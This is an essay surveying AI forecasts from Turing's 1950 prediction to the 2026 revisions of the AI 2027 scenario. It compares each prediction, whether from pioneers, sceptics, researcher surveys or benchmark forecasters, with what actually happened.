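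Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a machine could meet this standard and still be noticeably less convincing than a person.

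No program met Turing's prediction in 2000. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at an event in London, which was just enough. But it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could excuse its poor English and gaps in its knowledge. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, got a much clearer result in 2025, when they had people chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a particular personality, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. Turing's prediction therefore came true 25 years late, or 14 years late if one accepts the 2014 result.

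Turing expected about a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes, to be enough. Ordinary computers had that much by 2000, so he was roughly right about the hardware, but he underestimated how hard the program would be to write. Today's leading language models need thousands of times as much storage.

He also believed that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He gave no test for this, and people still disagree about whether machines think.

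### Simon and Newell's predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell. It appeared in a journal as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). In it, they made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) gives the context for these predictions.

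| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | How late |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | 30 years |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996; AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 | 29 or 59 years |
| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | In 1997 an American concert audience took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing | about 30 years, on a loose reading |
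| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about programs | It hasn't happened | |

Only the chess prediction has an obvious test. For mathematics, the date the prediction came true depends on what counts as important. Some good mathematicians had failed to prove the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but few people would call it a major problem. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is important by any reasonable standard. For music, Simon and Newell didn't say which critics had to agree, or how many. According to the speech, a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music that a "competent judge" found aesthetically interesting, so a generous reader could say this prediction had nearly come true when they made it.

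They had little evidence, and they warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One program could learn to tell two printed letters apart, another could find proofs in logic, and a third played a fair game of checkers. Several knew the rudiments of chess. The forecast that a program would go from the rudiments to the world championship in ten years was a guess, because nobody had yet measured how fast chess programs were improving.

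Some people were sceptical at once. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about Newell and Simon's chess program and laughed at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess". A *Letter to the Editor* in the journal that printed the speech offered "Never make negative predictions" as a rule for anyone who wants to become an honoured prophet in their own time.

Simon and Newell also made a much larger claim in the speech, that in "a visible future" computers would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This is the closest they came to predicting human-level AI, and they gave no date for it.

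### Good's receding dates

I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, predicted its date four times in eleven years. He first estimated "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture for IBM. Muehlhauser found the 1962 and 1970 versions.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
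| 1959 | "A really useful" artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that could design its own successor, followed by an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, far better than any person at all intellectual activities | more likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

All of these dates have passed, and no machine yet fits Good's definition of ultraintelligence. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved from 1978 to 1994, an average of two years later for each year that passed.

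A list of missed dates omits the qualifications Good attached to his predictions. His 1959 estimate applied only if someone built the machine within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1965 he said only that the machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. A forecaster who judges such odds correctly will still be wrong up to half the time, so a single miss is weak evidence against him.

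He was far better at predicting what the technology would look like. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he expected the machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to be very good with language and to learn partly from rewards and punishments. That describes today's language models fairly well. He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, which today's models don't use.

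Even his hardware forecast was too early. He wrote that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses a second by 1980, but processors did not reach that speed until about 2000.

In his 1959 lecture, Good also predicted that good machines would arrive suddenly. He thought no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so there would be "only a very short transition period" between having no very good machines and having many exceedingly good ones. This was wrong. Companies have used AI profitably since the 1980s, and the transition has already lasted decades.

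### Minsky, Simon and *Life* magazine

In 1961 Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 then and died in 2016, before any machine had done so. His prediction was not wrong, however, because he said only that this might happen.

Minsky made a firmer prediction in 1967. He wrote that within a generation, few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then a computer could play world-class chess, but none could hold a sensible conversation or reliably describe a photograph. Language models have since moved into most areas of intellectual work, about 30 years late, though METR's tests of judgment suggest that a few remain beyond them.

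Muehlhauser checked the original texts and found that some of the most famous predictions were less extreme than they sound when quoted. People often cite Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including work on rough ground, service work that depends on meeting people face to face, and some kinds of problem-solving. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. The passage only partly supports this reading, because Simon's reason was comparative advantage, the economic principle that people do the work at which they are least outmatched, even when machines could do all of it. His prediction of what machines would be able to do by 1980 was still wrong.

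The most extreme quotation, and the worst sourced, comes from Darrach (1970), a *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quotes Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" (by 1978 at the latest) there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would teach itself to the level of a genius.

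Minsky vehemently denied having said this. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation made up. There are good reasons to believe him. The article misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing" and describes the robot as ready to roam the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach never saw it demonstrated and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

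Minsky later said that he and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had agreed that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could find no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, so Minsky may have misremembered how cautious he was in 1970. The forecast is nearly useless because it can't be proven wrong until the 2370s.

### What other researchers expected

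Simon, Good and Minsky weren't typical. In a 1972 survey, the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on or close to machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human.

| Answer | Share | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | none |

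The largest group was right, since computers had not reached human level by 2022, but the 59% who expected this within fifty years were too optimistic. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. Muehlhauser knows of no similar survey until 2005.

He concludes that excitement about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed them as something that might arrive in the next couple of decades, partly because they remembered the earlier failures.

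The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow job. One of them, R1, worked out the parts needed for computer orders and saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser examined a collection of published forecasts and found only three predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, none of them based on expert systems. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn that inflated expectations would lead to another collapse in funding.

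In 1981, Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. According to the jacket of a book about the project, quoted in The New York Review of Books, the machines would be able to "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments" and understand speech and writing. The project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million. It had built fast computers for logical inference, but they couldn't understand ordinary speech or writing. Language models can now do most of what the jacket described, about thirty years after the deadline, but they use neural networks rather than the formal logic on which the project was based.

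### Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, although someone could argue that the means already existed, and 2030 has not yet passed.

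Ray Kurzweil made many more predictions, and most of them were specific enough to check. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described the technology of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them. The volunteers made 531 assessments, working through the statements in random order and counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011.

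| Grade | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

Kurzweil was right 42% of the time, or 48% excluding the statements that nobody could classify. Armstrong and colleagues call this impressive because many of the predictions were detailed. One was that people would combine the spare capacity of computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers as powerful as a human brain. But it is hard to judge how impressive the result is without knowing how well an informed person in 1999 could have done with safer guesses.

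Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions as correct. Armstrong and colleagues think this gap is a reason to trust his method more than his judgment, because someone who marks his wrong predictions as correct can't learn from them. His longer-range predictions did worse. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, volunteers judged more than half plainly false.

Kurzweil has also long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. This has already happened by Turing's own standard, but in 2002 Kurzweil bet on a much harder version, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours. That bet runs until 2029.

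### The sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the best-known early attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), for the RAND Corporation. In his view, early successes in the field had repeatedly led to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way. He also argued that people understand ambiguous language from its context and recognise objects largely through unconscious processes, and that the programs of his day had nothing comparable.

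Armstrong and colleagues find Dreyfus's predictions astoundingly good for their time, and often right for the right reasons. Muehlhauser agrees, and adds that AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or misrepresented what he said.

Dreyfus mistook the difficulties of his time for permanent limits. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to consider non-digital machines. He lost a game of chess to a digital computer in 1967, and digital computers can now translate, win quiz shows and handle ambiguous sentences.

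Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time, which applied explicit rules to symbols. On this narrower reading, Dreyfus was largely right, since the later advances came mainly from neural networks that learn from examples.

Armstrong and colleagues write that Dreyfus proved more reliable than the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, although by all reasonable measures the organisers should have been more reliable. A reader in 1965 would have had trouble knowing whom to believe, because Dreyfus was an outsider with no training in computing and the organisers included some of the world's best computer scientists. Their proposal was careful and divided into specific problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected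 a significant advance on at least one of these if ten people worked on them for a summer.

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed AI for a British research council in 1973. He reported that the field had not delivered what its leaders promised, and he blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead three moves by each side means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. A program that worked on a toy problem could therefore fail on a realistic one.

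Lighthill was right about the programs of his time. His report led the British government to end its support for AI research at all but two universities, and the government restored it only in the 1980s. But programs later overcame the combinatorial explosion in chess. Deep Blue did so with fast hardware and rules for skipping unpromising moves. AlphaZero learned which moves deserved attention, and it played much better than Deep Blue while examining far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second. Lighthill's claim that the general-purpose robot was a mirage has held up longer than the rest of his case.

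Sceptics of machine translation had a mixed record. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machines couldn't translate because translation needs intuition, and he was wrong. In 1966 an American advisory committee correctly reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The committee made no prediction about the distant future.

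Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, may have had the best record. In 1963 he expected neural networks to produce little that was spectacular in the next decade or two, and he was right. In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new kind of computer, in which no single component has a simple, describable function. Today's neural networks fit that description, although they run as programs on digital chips. Shannon gave no date for human-level machines, saying only that the prospect was "a long way in the future".

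### A collection of 95 dated predictions

To judge how well forecasters did in general, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Two researchers had collected the predictions for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median when a prediction combined several experts' opinions. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or only for superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted. This was crude, but there were about as many predictions of partial AI as of superintelligence.

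The predicted dates, leaving out those beyond 2100, had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 years for non-experts such as journalists and novelists. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so most experts must have missed the true date by a wide margin, whatever it turns out to be.

| | Number of predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 (39%) |

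Both groups most often placed human-level AI about twenty years away, as did the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012. That distance is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to check the prediction during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They found no support for this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

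Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor predictions before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts do well when they make similar judgments many times and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that takes only hard work, which people can schedule fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something whose date nobody could predict.

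Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but only 15 of the 95 dates had passed by 2012, far too few to compare the two groups' accuracy. The prediction "in about twenty years" was badly wrong in 1970, when it meant 1990, but in 2012 it meant 2032, which in late 2026 looks reasonable and to some forecasters even late.

The collection also draws on a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser examined a version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on a website that the Singularity Institute had created. The people who built the collection seem to have gathered the forecasts that were easiest to find, and a search among machine-learning researchers might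 have produced different results.

### "They were wrong before"

Many people conclude from this history that current predictions of human-level AI are wrong too. The argument runs as follows.

1. Every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early.
2. The predictions people remember are a fair sample of those that people made.
3. Today's forecasters work in much the same way as the earlier ones.
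4. Therefore today's predictions are probably too early as well.

The first premise is true, but it would be true even if the forecasters had been excellent. Suppose a hundred people predict when something will happen, and half guess too early and half too late, so the group is unbiased. On the day before it happens, all fifty predictions that have come due will have failed.

The size of the errors is more informative. Good's predicted date of 1978 is already 48 years too early, which shows that he badly misjudged the difficulty.

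The long wait is also evidence. By a rule the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, something that has failed to happen in *n* tries has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening on the next. If each year since the Dartmouth conference counts as a failed try, there have been 70, so the chance is 1 in 72 for the next year and about 12% for the next ten years. In 1966, after ten failures, the rule would have given 48% for the following decade. Past failure is therefore a good reason to be less confident than Simon or Minsky, but even by this crude rule, human-level AI in the next decade isn't wildly unlikely. The rule also leaves out how capable AI has become.

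The second premise is false, because the predictions people remember are the extreme ones. Many more people have heard of the prediction of "three to eight years" in *Life* than know that two years later, 42% of researchers expected to wait more than fifty. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contained no view on how soon human-level machines would come. Some modern lists make the selection worse. AGIRecord, an anonymous website, has a section in each entry on why people consider the prediction incorrect, and a list of failures can't show what share of all predictions failed.

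Skeptics such as Taube and Dreyfus were also wrong when they claimed that AI would never do certain things. If Minsky's mistaken predictions are a reason to distrust his successors, these mistakes are also a reason to distrust people who say that AI will never do something.

The third premise matters most, and chess is a good test of it. In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. In 1990 Kurzweil extrapolated the rising ratings of chess programs and predicted that one would beat the world champion by 1998. Deep Blue did so in 1997. Both predictions looked about a decade ahead, but by 1990 there was a measured trend to extrapolate. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that forecasters tend to do better with models than with unaided judgment.

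Failed predictions based on judgment are weak evidence against a forecast based on a measured trend, at least when the forecast is about the thing measured. Forecasting human-level AI from such a trend still takes judgment, because forecasters have to decide what level of the measure would correspond to it. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of a human brain and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match it before 2010. Computers reached that speed in time, but nobody knew how to make them think like people.

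## Predictions about AI since 2012 and how they fared

Most AI forecasts before 2012 came from individuals, and few people checked them afterwards. Since then, researchers have asked hundreds or thousands of specialists the same questions, with dates attached, and tournaments have scored forecasters on their predictions for particular benchmarks. Forecasters in this period have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would progress in language, mathematics and programming, and overestimated how quickly it would advance robots and self-driving cars and replace whole professions.

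### The 2016 survey of researchers

In the spring of 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. They reported the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The table gives the year by which respondents collectively gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached. The outcomes up to 2023 come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which the writer Scott Alexander graded the survey's predictions that year.

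| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a video game | 2019 | not by 2023 | at least 4 years too fast |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 1 year too slow |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | not by 2023 | at least 1 year too fast |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022 | 2 years too slow |
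| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too slow |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too slow |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too slow |
| Turn a video of a scene into one from a new angle | 2028 | 2021 | 7 years too slow |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too slow |

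The date for the Putnam contest is when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems. The highest human score that year was 90.

Alexander judged the researchers' forecasts more favorably. He counted six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came later, and called the researchers' accuracy "mind-boggling". He gives their forecast for the history essay as 2023, which would be exactly right, but the paper's figure is 9.6 years, which means 2026. Grace and colleagues had asked some respondents to name a year and others to give the chance of success by a fixed year, and then averaged the two. Alexander seems to have used only the named years, which tend to be earlier. By the paper's figures, the researchers clearly expected progress in language to come later than it did.

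One of the hardest milestones was for AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, which respondents expected in 2059. OpenAI's results in the autumn of 2026 meet most of that description 33 years early, but the milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems, and people gave OpenAI's model the problems.

The AI researchers surveyed were most cautious about their own jobs. They expected machines to be able to replace surgeons within 31 to 46 years, depending on where the respondents had studied, but to need 80 to 124 years to be able to replace AI researchers.

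### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, and their forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than expected and none came late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

AI had already reached some of these milestones before the survey. The program Pluribus beat poker champions in 2019, but respondents expected this to happen in 2027. The question may have misled them, since people don't expect a forecasting survey to ask about the past. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which respondents had placed four to ten years away.

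Alexander suspects that many respondents were expressing how hard a task sounded rather than working out a date. For them, "about six years" may have meant hard but not impossible, whatever the current year. Someone who reasons like this keeps pushing the date back. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if it had stayed the same number of years away.

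In the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The expected date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. But the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If respondents had based their overall date on the tasks, the two should have moved by more similar amounts.

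The 2023 respondents also expected AI to take until 2050 to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers gave a date of about 2054. AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

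### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmarks make fairer tests of forecasters, because nobody has to judge whether an essay is good enough. The forecasts below come from a 2021 contest described on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, a survey of 421 people that the website AI Digest ran and Epoch AI helped to grade, and Todd and Cotra. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. LEAP is a panel that regularly collects forecasts about AI.

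| Made | By | Measure | Due | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | superforecasters | MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| 2021 | superforecasters | MATH, problems from school contests | June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| around January 2025 | AI Digest survey | Cybench, hacking contests | end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| around January 2025 | AI Digest survey | OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer screen | end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
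| around January 2025 | AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| around January 2025 | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| around January 2025 | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 2025 | Todd | FrontierMath | end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
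| 2025 | Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 2025 | most of the LEAP panel | 80% time horizon | end of 2026 | 3 hours | passed in April |
| January 2026 | Cotra | 50% time horizon | end of 2026 | 24 hours | about a working week by November |

The superforecasters missed by more on MATH than on MMLU. The best model in early 2021 solved about 7% of the problems, and they forecast 13%, which would double the odds of solving a problem. The actual result was 50%, which required the odds to double almost four times. The superforecasters had thought even 20% was extremely unlikely. Jacob Steinhardt, the professor who ran the contest, had expected still slower progress.

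Steinhardt did better a year later, after he had seen how fast scores could rise. For July 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle.

The AI Digest respondents were close on most of the benchmarks, but their forecasts were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, some ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected companies to train hard for the test and scores to rise quickly towards the maximum. Epoch AI later found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to beat their combined record to reach the forecast of 88%.

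Cotra came third among the 421 respondents, but her forecast a year later was too cautious. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

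Models had reached a working week by November. If that means about 40 hours, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her March guess may turn out to be too high by more than a factor of two.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament with prize money on the forecasting website Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasters showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, because their underestimates of benchmark scores offset their overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

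Their forecasts were only a little better than chance. On a scale where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the plausible range, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions on all topics on the site. Forecasts made two years ahead were about as good as those made less than a year ahead. Prieto warns that some questions had little to do with AI, such as several about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

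### Claims that progress had hit a wall

While most forecasters were underestimating AI, some people argued that it was about to stall. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and argued that substantial progress would need better algorithms, "rather than just scale". This prediction was partly right. Google's Minerva, which reached 50% on MATH in 2022, was very large, but it had also trained on a great deal of mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning and chose its most common answer from many attempts.

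In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that making neural networks bigger would not make them reliable. He gave no date or test, so nobody can strictly score the essay. Models still make confident mistakes, but their benchmark scores haven't plateaued. Minerva's result came three months after the essay, and GPT-4 about a year after it.

Similar claims returned in November 2024, when several news outlets reported that AI companies were getting smaller gains from training ever larger models. That may have been true, but reasoning models had just given developers another way to improve AI, and according to Epoch AI's index, overall progress had already sped up in April 2024.

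They came back again in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was also correcting his earlier view that there were good arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and no model passed eight hours until February 2026.

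*METR Time Horizons* predicted in February 2026 that the faster pace would not last. The essay attributed the pace to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, and argued that this increase could not continue once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. By November 2026 there was no sign of a slowdown, and the latest doubling time was about 3.6 months. It is too early to judge the forecast for 2027.

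A second forecast in the same essay already looks too slow. The essay suggests that to double the speed of research inside AI companies, models would need a time horizon of about six months, which they might reach in early 2028. METR estimated a doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic in October 2026, when horizons were closer to a week.

### Driverless cars, radiologists and company leaders

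The best-known forecasts that came too early are about whole jobs, or about AI in general.

| Made | By | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Hospitals employ more radiologists than before |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | Over a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road | 2020 | Tesla's first public rides began in June 2025, with a handful of cars |
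| March 2024 | Musk | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | 2025 | Not by the end of 2025 |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | True of many teams at Anthropic by October, according to Amodei, but not of the industry |

In November 2016, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. He then said it might take ten, which people who quote him usually leave out. The ten years ended in November 2026. Programs now read some kinds of scan very well, but radiologists also examine patients, perform procedures and advise other doctors. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of images,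 and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if the whole job was going away.

Tesla's robotaxis arrived in 2025, five years later than Musk had predicted, and even then an employee rode in each car to watch over it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, came much closer to the capability he described when it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Musk was nearly right about when a car could drive itself around a city, but he predicted hundreds of times more cars than the roughly 2,500 Waymo had five years after that opening.

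His claim about AI smarter than any human is hard to judge because he didn't say how to test it. It fails on any strict reading, since Newsroom America reports that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in November 2026.

Amodei's prediction missed by less. Whether he was a month or so late or much further off depends on whose code he meant, which he didn't specify. He also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year, but only as a possibility.

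Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that anything they promised in six months would take between six and 18. He ranks them above the superforecasters, who underestimated progress the most. His ranking covers software over a short period, and would look different if it included robotaxi predictions.

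### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, AI takes over all programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Todd notes that the project chose the single most likely course of events. Its forecasters' median dates were later, because AI could be delayed by decades but could not arrive much sooner than 2027.

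The AI 2027 scenario contains many checkable numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the estimate to 75%. The events the scenario places in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, or from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%.

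This average combines very different results. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found an error in the time-horizon curve they published. Actual time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace on that curve, but at 104% of the pace their model implied.

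Their expectations have moved in both directions since. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher", which is harder to build, is an AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
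|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | full automation of coding, in the scenario | early 2027 | early 2027 |
| January 2026 | automated coder, median | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder, median | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher, median | around the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher, likely date | 2027 | 2027 |

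The table overstates the lengthening between April 2025 and January 2026, because it compares a most likely date with medians. But Lifland and Kokotajlo did lengthen their timelines, partly because they had come to think that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed. They also expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow down.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave both measurements and a judgment as reasons for the earlier dates in April. METR's enlarged task set showed faster growth, and new models stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings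 the date forward by about six months.

By August they had lost some confidence in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but their dates hardly changed.

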